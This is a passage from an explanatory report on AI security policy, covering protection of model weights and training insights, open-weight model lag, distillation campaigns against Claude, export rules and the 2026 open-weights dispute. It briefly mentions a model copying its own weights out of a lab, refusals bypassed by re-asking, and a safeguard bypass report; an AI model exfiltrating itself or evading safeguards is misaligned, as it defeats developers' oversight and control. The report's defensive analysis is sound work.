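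This would make it hard to train one model across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff might carry updates between sites once a day. They also want laboratories to approach chip makers now, because new security features take years to develop.

Slower research could hurt a company more than construction costs. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that halving a company's speed for the sake of security is untenable when its closest competitor is only months behind. Nevo adds that a company suffers only part of the harm when someone steals its model, so it has too little reason to pay for protection that its competitors don't buy.

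RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It proposes WSL5 data centers that only run trained models, and claims that developers could build them today with proven technology. One-way links would control which direction data can travel. Such a site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency services, not for general use. RAND's next step would be to build a prototype of the design.

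### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A 1 TB file contains 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

A developer can gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Without a limit, a thief who got in at midnight would have the whole file before anyone came to work. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take about nine days. If the limit is in the hardware, an intruder can't remove it by taking over the software.

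The limit also applies to legitimate traffic. The last column of this table assumes that each token takes four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens a second.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 TB | Users the model could answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | about 600,000 |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | about 6,000 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 3 months | about 600 |
| 0.25 Mbit/s | 1 year | about 150 |

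A cap of 10 Mbit/s would be enough for a laboratory's own researchers but far too low for a single site serving a popular chatbot. Every additional site with a copy of the weights also gives a thief another route for extracting them. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some called them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work. Each view could be right for some uses of a model.

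Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and say that a laboratory needs other controls where this isn't true. They suggest ways to reduce the output. For example, the computers inside could remove the model's long chains of reasoning and send out only its answers. Or the model could write a plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside could carry it out.

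A nine-day delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in that time. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. To make the transfer last a year, a developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 0.25 Mbit/s. By then, at Ho's best guess for the rate of progress, training an equally good model would take a tenth of the compute. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) shows that compression can greatly shorten a transfer, so a developer that bases its cap on the full size of the file will overestimate how much time it has.

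A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so WSL4 bans unauthorised devices and WSL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters.

### What laboratories promise and what outsiders can check

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of AI companies, has compared the promises three companies made in their safety policies. The table describes the policies as of around 2025. Companies revise them, so the terms in force in late 2026 may differ.

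| Company | Commitment | Weakness, according to AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, which it said it had in place; later, protection against states for models that dramatically speed up AI development | The current standard excludes state programmes that target the company and insiders who can request access to systems that process weights; the later standard had no details |
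| OpenAI | A "High" security standard, with a "Critical" one to follow | It doesn't say which attackers the standard should stop |
| Google DeepMind | WSL2 to WSL4, depending on what the model can do | These are recommendations, with no details and no way to hold the company to them |

All three policies allow the company to do less if its competitors do less. Nevo points out that DeepMind planned only WSL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders.

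There is much less evidence about what the companies do. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Google said in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 that it had aligned the model with RAND's second level, but this was the company's own description. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the WSL5 draft, guessed in a talk (*Security*, 2025) that most leading laboratories were finishing WSL2 and moving towards WSL3, that a few might have started on WSL4, and that some were much further behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Any laboratory that allowed this had not met WSL2, which permits weights only on servers.

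AI Lab Watch argues that a company couldn't easily prove its level of security, so its competitors have reason to suspect it of cutting corners. There is also no complete standard to test a company against. FAI, a think tank in Washington, finds in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* that existing standards don't adequately cover the copies of a model that developers save during training. NIST, the US standards agency, was still analysing such gaps in July 2026, when it published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*.

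Some laboratories are helping to prepare for the higher levels. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the WSL5 draft, although the draft says that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have also published a design paper on confidential computing. Neither document commits a laboratory to reaching WSL5 by a particular date.

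By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

AI Frontiers also describes breaches that exposed information or access rather than weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A company can revoke access to a model, but someone who has the weights can keep using it indefinitely.

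The public record is a poor guide to how often theft happens. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How weights get out and who would notice

RAND's experts worried more consistently about insiders than about most other threats. An employee may already have the permissions that an outside hacker would spend months trying to get. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. A dishonest employee with access to weights could steal them in the same way.

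Laboratories can require two people to approve any sensitive action and can vet their staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting but aren't sure a private company can do enough without government help. Thiergart thinks American security clearances take too long for the industry, and many of its technical staff are not US citizens.

The model itself could also act as an insider by trying to copy its own weights to the outside, and Thiergart and colleagues want to guard against this. Many of the defences are the same as those against spies, but their draft leaves measures specific to AI systems for a later version.

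Training produces many copies of the weights that could be stolen. Barnett notes that developers usually train a frontier model as many copies on different chips and save many checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. A developer needs checkpoints to resume a long run after a failure, but FAI points out that each one is also a portable copy of the model. So even if a developer protects the finished file well, someone could still steal a nearly finished version from a backup system.

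Some customers run a model on their own premises, where they control the hardware and the developer has to rely on their staff and guards. Confidential computing could in principle let these customers use the model without seeing its weights. But Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks, and a dishonest customer would have plenty of time to carry one out.

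The developer still has its weights after a theft, so it has to look for other signs, such as unusual traffic or an employee opening files for no good reason. It can also set up decoys that no honest user would touch. FAI warns that ordinary monitoring may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Staff may also hesitate to stop a training run to investigate an alarm, because idle chips are expensive.

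A developer will soon discover a theft if the thief posts the weights online, but it may never discover one by a foreign state that quietly uses the weights for its own research, even if a similar model later appears abroad.

### Why a state can't prove that it deleted a model

Suppose two rival states agree to destroy a dangerous model. Inspectors from one can watch technicians from the other wipe a set of drives, but they also need to know that no other copy exists, and a file of about 1 TB is easy to hide.

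A complete record of every copy made since the start of training would help, but Barnett argues that even a tamper-proof record wouldn't be enough, because someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the chips give off as they work. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside spy, since the developer has the chips in its own building. A state could therefore delete every copy and still have no way to convince its rival that it had. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

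WSL5 protects a developer from outsiders, but it doesn't solve the inspectors' problem, which is that the developer itself may be hiding a copy of the weights. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, the company's own head of security or a site manager certifies the building. A rival government would have no reason to accept that certification.

Barnett would keep watching the developer for attempts to move the weights elsewhere, but he accepts that this may miss a copy moved before the surveillance began.

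### Is it worth the effort?

Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, thinks RAND's advice is good security policy but useless for something like frontier weights. He mainly compares them to the source code of the operating system Unix, which its owners tried to restrict from about 1975 to 1995 while people at universities copied it anyway. Then Linux, a free alternative, made the secret nearly worthless. Muffett adds that hobbyists were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 PCs less than two years after the first big leak. He thinks the winners will be those who share the most and innovate fastest.

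His comparison is better evidence about how long a secret stays valuable than about whether anyone can keep it. Universities needed the Unix code for research, so its owners gave it to them, whereas a developer can let millions of people use a model without giving any of them the weights. Muffett is also writing about commercial leadership. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, delaying its spread by even a year or two would be worthwhile.

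The argument that weights can't be protected is harder to answer. Brundage disagrees with it but presents it fairly. An attacker has to succeed only once. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite serious precautions there. The Natanz attack reportedly cost about $1 billion. A state might well spend as much to steal a model that cost more than that to train.

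Brundage thinks a developer can make theft cost more than training an equivalent model, enough to deter most thieves. He points out that organisations routinely protect the private keys that secure the internet, even though billions of people depend on them every day. Weights are easier to protect than keys because a key is so small that it could leak through almost any channel, but harder because weights have to be spread across many complex chips, while a key can stay inside one simple device.

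A developer that wants this protection has to decide early. AI Lab Watch doubts that anyone could go from ordinary security to WSL5 in less than about two years at a reasonable price. Nevo suggests that a developer who discovers after training that a model is dangerous could move it to a small, highly secure site. That would protect the copy there, but the developer couldn't be sure that nobody had stolen a copy from a less secure system before the move.

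## Weights released openly and models copied from their outputs

Even if a laboratory keeps its weights secure, another company can publish a model that is almost as good. The laboratory's customers can also train another model on the answers its model gives them. Protecting the weights is therefore most valuable when no other developer is close to matching the laboratory's model.

### How far behind the open models are

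Researchers measure the lag by taking an open-weight model and looking for closed models that got a similar result earlier. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, looks only at hacking and covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a hacking figure from October 2026 for GLM-5.2's successor.

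| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, long attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, long attack on a simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 months |
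| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Overall, AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch's October figure makes it less certain that the gap in hacking is closing.

The long attack has 32 steps and no active defenders, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats it as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already trailed the leading models in hacking when it came out seven months earlier. The headline range therefore describes the best open model better than it describes open models in general.

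Open models may also be far from catching up even when the lag is short. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that this kind of measurement gives the gap at one level of ability, while the best closed model may be well above that level. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

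The true gap may be larger than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't tune their models to, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. That would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform below their actual ability.

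The gap also varies a lot between skills. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, approached US frontier performance in July 2026 at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 did complete the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

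### How long guarding the weights helps

Suppose a laboratory releases a model through a chatbot and nobody steals the weights. On Epoch's average, anyone can download a model with about the same score four months later. If a cap on outgoing data made stealing a 1 TB file take a year, open developers would, at that rate, match the model eight months before the thief finished.

Guarding the weights still keeps the newest model away from rivals, and a laboratory that protects each new model can keep a lead of a few months indefinitely. Protection is more valuable for a model that the laboratory never releases, since nobody can train on its answers, and for a dangerous skill in which open models are far behind, as K3 was. But security alone can't keep a given level of ability out of general circulation for years. A government that wanted to do that would also have to slow the followers down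 or restrict what they publish.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an open model of similar ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November, though AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open developers can repeat those jumps.

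Once such a model is released, its developer can't see who is using it, and its refusals offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. V4-Pro was also cheap to run. One long attempt at a network attack cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

### Copying a model from its answers

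Distillation lets a follower learn from a closed model without ever seeing its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how it says three Chinese companies did this to its Claude models:

1. They got access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so they went through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, another takes its place.
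2. They wrote large numbers of prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, such as coding and the use of software tools.
3. They collected what Claude produced. Some of this was ordinary answers. Some was step-by-step reasoning, which DeepSeek obtained by asking Claude to reconstruct the thinking behind a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.
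4. They used the results to train their own models.

The copier therefore needs a reasonably good model to start from, as well as engineers and chips. It needs far less compute than developing the same skills alone would, and much less data than pre-training takes. If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would total 16 billion tokens, about 5% of the text GPT-3 trained on. At four bytes a token, that is 64 GB, a sixteenth of the size of a 1 TB weight file. This text leaves the laboratory as normal answers to customers, so even the strictest protection of the weights wouldn't stop the copying.

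The copy learns best the skills that the copier asks the original model about. It is a different network with different weights, and it gets no direct training in abilities that the copier never asked about or the original refused to show. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to write an attack gives the copier no example to train on, but K3 may be weak at hacking for other reasons.

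Anthropic thinks illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Losing them would make a copy easier to misuse than the original, even if it were less capable.

### What the companies say they have detected

The numbers below are Anthropic's own claims. The first three come from its February 2026 post, and the last comes from a letter to two US senators, described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

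| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for the first three together |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | |
| Alibaba (April 22 to June 5, 2026) | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |

In February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

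The Alibaba figures work out to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would be unremarkable for someone who uses a chatbot at work, so single accounts are hard to catch. A provider has to look instead for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, or thousands of variations on the same prompt. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

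Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and other data attached to the requests, but outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Even if its counts of exchanges are right, they don't show how much copying improved the companies' models. Anthropic claims that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, yet DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for under 1% of the exchanges reported in February.

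This matters for anyone who reads the short lag as evidence that chip controls don't work. Blocking distillation would lengthen the lag if Chinese developers are only months behind because they can train on Claude's answers, but it would change little if they are close because their own methods are good. Anthropic's figures don't show which explanation is right.

The US government has backed the companies. In April 2026 Kratsios signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, and promised to share intelligence with American developers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that a House committee advanced the same week. The bill would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, IAPS says it wants the government to go further and address the link between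 distillation and access to advanced chips. Commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the American campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's progress.

### What the law restricts

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued an export framework that included a category for model weights, 4E091. The category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. The department said in May that it was rescinding the framework, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the withdrawal as a policy of non-enforcement.

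Even without the exemption, the rule would not have restricted open models, because its threshold was too high. Epoch's available estimates of training compute for leading open-weight models from mid-2025 to early 2026 range from 4 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, around a twentieth of the limit. One of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, scored slightly higher than xAI's closed Grok 4 had six months earlier, with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated training compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the estimate for a model copied from another's outputs excludes the compute used to train that teacher model. Still, a developer can clearly publish a model close to the frontier while staying far below a threshold meant for frontier models.

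In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, after a report of a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice and switched the models off for everyone. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the order after 18 days.

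Lawyers doubt that the order was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that handing someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology, but answering their prompts probably doesn't. The government could reply that distillation makes access a kind of release. But American rules on giving technology to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The regulations also exclude software that its owner has distributed widely. Existing export law is therefore better suited to keeping unreleased weights from spreading than to stopping a developer from publishing them.

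The European Union regulates developers by training compute and doesn't prohibit open release. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. The open models with training compute estimates in Epoch's data are below that threshold. Gomes (2026) also notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the European Commission's guidelines impose duties on people who modify a model only if the modification is significant, and that removing a model's safeguards can take too little compute to count as significant.

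China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They don't cover research and development that doesn't involve offering such a service, so they are poorly suited to keeping weights from spreading abroad.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made open weights a political question in Washington. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group of 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter against restrictions, and by August 3 it had more than 270 signatories. OpenAI signed after the letter was published. Two days before publication, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as allies against open models.

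Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let organisations use advanced AI without training it themselves or depending on one supplier. Its signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more people will find and fix problems in a model they can examine. They also think relying on a few closed models creates dangerous single points of failure. They want the law to deal with unlawful extraction through distillation without restricting distillation itself, which most developers use.

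Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether that government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it gives only to its army. He also worries about misuse by others, but doesn't think banning American businesses from using a model would stop criminals. He would restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

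Amodei and the signatories both want targeted action on unlawful distillation, and neither wants a ban, so they agree on more than the public argument suggested. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's example is biology, where an attacker might use a capable model to make a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. The signatories' argument works best for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it.

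The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes arguments for and against open weights. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A critic in the same article responds that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, much faster than a hospital can.

Amodei's testing requirement is closer to a ban than he makes it sound. The test controls a model's spread only if developers may not publish models that fail it, which amounts to a ban on releasing those models. Such a ban may be justified for a model that could help cause a pandemic. The same test would restrict open developers more, because a closed model that fails could still go to a small group of vetted users, whereas published weights go to everyone. Critics of closed laboratories, including the Trump administration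 adviser David Sacks, have warned that this kind of scrutiny could protect large companies from competition. Many signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips people use to run open models.

### Where users go if a country restricts release

Gomes argues that restricting open weights can make AI less safe, because people who lose access to them turn to sources that nobody monitors. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and many can barely host one. If they can't download weights, their companies and governments must depend on foreign cloud providers or find unofficial sources. Some will turn to suppliers outside Western regulation, and regulators might then know less about how people use AI than they did before the restrictions.

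His evidence is mostly indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in one survey suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get round restrictions, but neither involves a restriction on publishing weights. He also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. Researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. However, OpenAI could withdraw that service, which isn't possible with weights that people have already downloaded.

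The argument is strong against a ban by one country. Most of the leading open-weight models in Epoch's data are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would remove few of them and push American users towards the rest. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would leave the files available to everyone else. The argument is much weaker if every country able to train such models enforces the same rule, because users can only move to a less governed model if somebody has published one. Amodei accepts that his testing requirement has the same problem and would need China's agreement to work. He thinks the American and Chinese governments might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, since those threaten China too.

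Gomes would rather allow wide release and put the safeguards into the chips that run the models. The secure hardware this requires isn't ready yet, and millions of existing chips would remain without it. The safeguards would also have to cover groups of chips as small as the dozen or so that are enough to run a leaked frontier model.

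## Keeping algorithms secret inside a laboratory

Even if a laboratory keeps its weights secret, its training methods can still get out. Methods are harder to guard than weights because researchers have to discuss them to do their jobs. A developer can keep a 1 TB file of weights on a few servers and give hardly anyone access, but knowledge of the methods is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of the most valuable parts take less than a minute to explain.

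Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a laboratory would need to protect its algorithmic insights against each of RAND's five classes of attacker. They leave each laboratory to decide which insights are worth protecting.

### What makes an insight easy to lose

The transformer's attention mechanism is a good example of a short and valuable insight. Before 2017, most language networks read a text one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. Attention lets the network compare each word directly with the others and draw most on the relevant ones. The core calculation fits on one line:

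attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Each word has three lists of numbers, one each in Q, K and V. Multiplying one word's list in Q by another's in K gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of those lists, keeps the scores from getting too large. Softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, which determine how much each word's list in V contributes to the result.

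Participants in RAND's workshop thought an insight like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An engineer who heard it in 2016 could have tested it on eight chips, as its inventors did.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect (size, access, medium and observability) and two that affect its value to a thief (transferability and shelf life). The table applies them to the attention mechanism, as if its inventors had kept it secret, and to a laboratory's complete training pipeline.

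| Property | Attention, if unpublished | A complete training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how much a thief has to carry | A few sentences | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access: who needs it for their work | Everyone who works on the network's design | Many engineers, though most need only a part |
| Medium: where it is | Memory, notes, a few lines of code | Code, settings, documents and engineers' experience |
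| Observability: what outsiders can infer from the product | Something, from the model's speed and test results | Very little |
| Transferability: whether it works elsewhere | Almost anywhere | Poorly, because it depends on the laboratory's own hardware and software |
| Shelf life: how long it gives an advantage | Years, unless somebody else finds it | Parts go out of date with each generation of models and chips |

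RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the pipeline is easier to protect than the attention mechanism because it is so large, even though the attention mechanism is more valuable.

Even a pipeline too large to memorise can leak, because an engineer can still remember the ten decisions that mattered most. They can also remember which experiments failed, and one theme in the experts' discussions was that knowing what doesn't work is valuable. The same recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in somebody's head, so a laboratory has to protect all three.

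### From need-to-know sharing to isolated sites

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the levels for weights, using the same classes of attacker and the same cumulative structure. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing secret knowledge so that no person or system holds more of it than the work requires.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds | Cost to researchers |
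|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private versions of models for internal tests; software that detects intruders | Almost none |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Need-to-know sharing; encrypted devices and messages; security training; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Formal compartments with access lists; labelled files; monitoring of unusual behaviour by staff | No personal devices or removable drives; slower collaboration |
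| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; isolated networks; two-person access; shielded and soundproof rooms | Travel approval; disclosure of relationships; review of publications and social media; searches on leaving |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Physically isolated sites; government-style clearance; separate suppliers for different compartments | No remote work; tighter travel limits; possibly living on site |

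Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented company to show how this would work. One team has a recipe for training models with much less compute than competitors need. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe's savings depend on the mix of data.

With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but Chen can still read all of the other team's files, and so can anyone who steals one employee's password.

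At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader. The leader sends only a summary of what Chen needs. At ISL3, each team's secrets form a compartment with a codeword. The summary goes through a logged channel, which raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything before.

At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her as the recipient, and the operating system tracks any file she makes from it. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content, and two people hand over the answer on a drive at a fixed place.

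From ISL2 onwards, a spy who broke into Chen's computer would get the summary but not the recipe. This works because the recipe is too complicated for a summary to reveal. A useful summary of an insight as short as attention might reveal the whole secret.

Marking and tracking also work only on files. An employee who understands an idea can repeat it outside without copying anything, so the upper levels restrict the employees themselves. At ISL5, an employee can work in only one of the most sensitive compartments at a time, and may need a cooling-off period before moving to another.

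AI tools can also leak secrets between compartments. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal one team's methods to someone on another team. At ISL4, a laboratory stops using assistants for this kind of work if they send data to outside companies.

ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare ISL3 to what defence contractors already do. They describe ISL4 and ISL5 as a fundamentally different way of operating, which might need government help and years of preparation. A laboratory can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. If it thought spies were more likely to go after the weights, it could aim for WSL4 for those and stay at ISL2 for its insights.

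At ISL5, access may be limited to people cleared by a single country. Brundage thinks requiring everyone at the leading American companies to have a clearance isn't viable, because so many of their essential staff are not citizens. Without those researchers, a company could lose the advantage it was trying to protect.

### Who judged the threats and the costs

The study draws on 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. The team also held eight interviews. It identified 44 methods of attack in nine categories, including hacking, stealing passwords, surveillance, break-ins, tampering with supplies and recruiting staff. It took 38 of the methods from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking.

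The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning attempts to get information from people by bribery, pressure or friendly conversation. They also thought amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because those attacks rely on careless staff or badly configured systems.

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, compartmentalisation and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were worth the money, while most experts from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states. Both sides of the debate over productivity accepted that security was necessary and that strict security would reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the loss.

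The participants' listed expertise is mostly in various kinds of security work, with one entry for AI research and one for AI safety. The panel is well placed to judge how a spy would get in, but less so to judge how much ISL4 would slow down research, which a laboratory has to work out before adopting it.

### A theft that left a trail

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. By then Ding had founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of that company's documents on Google's system: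 "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret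 theft*).

The case shows how little skill an insider may need. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding continued for a year. ISL3 includes software that looks for this kind of copying. Access may also have been a problem. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material.

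The public evidence doesn't show that the theft helped anyone build a better AI system. The defence said there was no proof that anyone had made commercial use of the files. The files also dealt more with hardware and infrastructure than with training methods. Prosecutors could prove the theft because Ding had copied thousands of pages, which left records that memorising a few ideas would not have left.

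The sentence also came more than four years after the first upload. A conviction may deter other employees, but it comes too late to protect a method that is valuable for only a few months.

### Employees who change jobs

Researchers often move between laboratories, and Brundage points out that they bring secrets with them. A company that hires an experienced engineer gets their judgement about what is worth trying, which is hard to separate from what they learned in confidence.

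In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former employee over trade secrets. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing secrets through people it had hired from xAI. The judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. She dismissed the case for good in June, as Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly claimed that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

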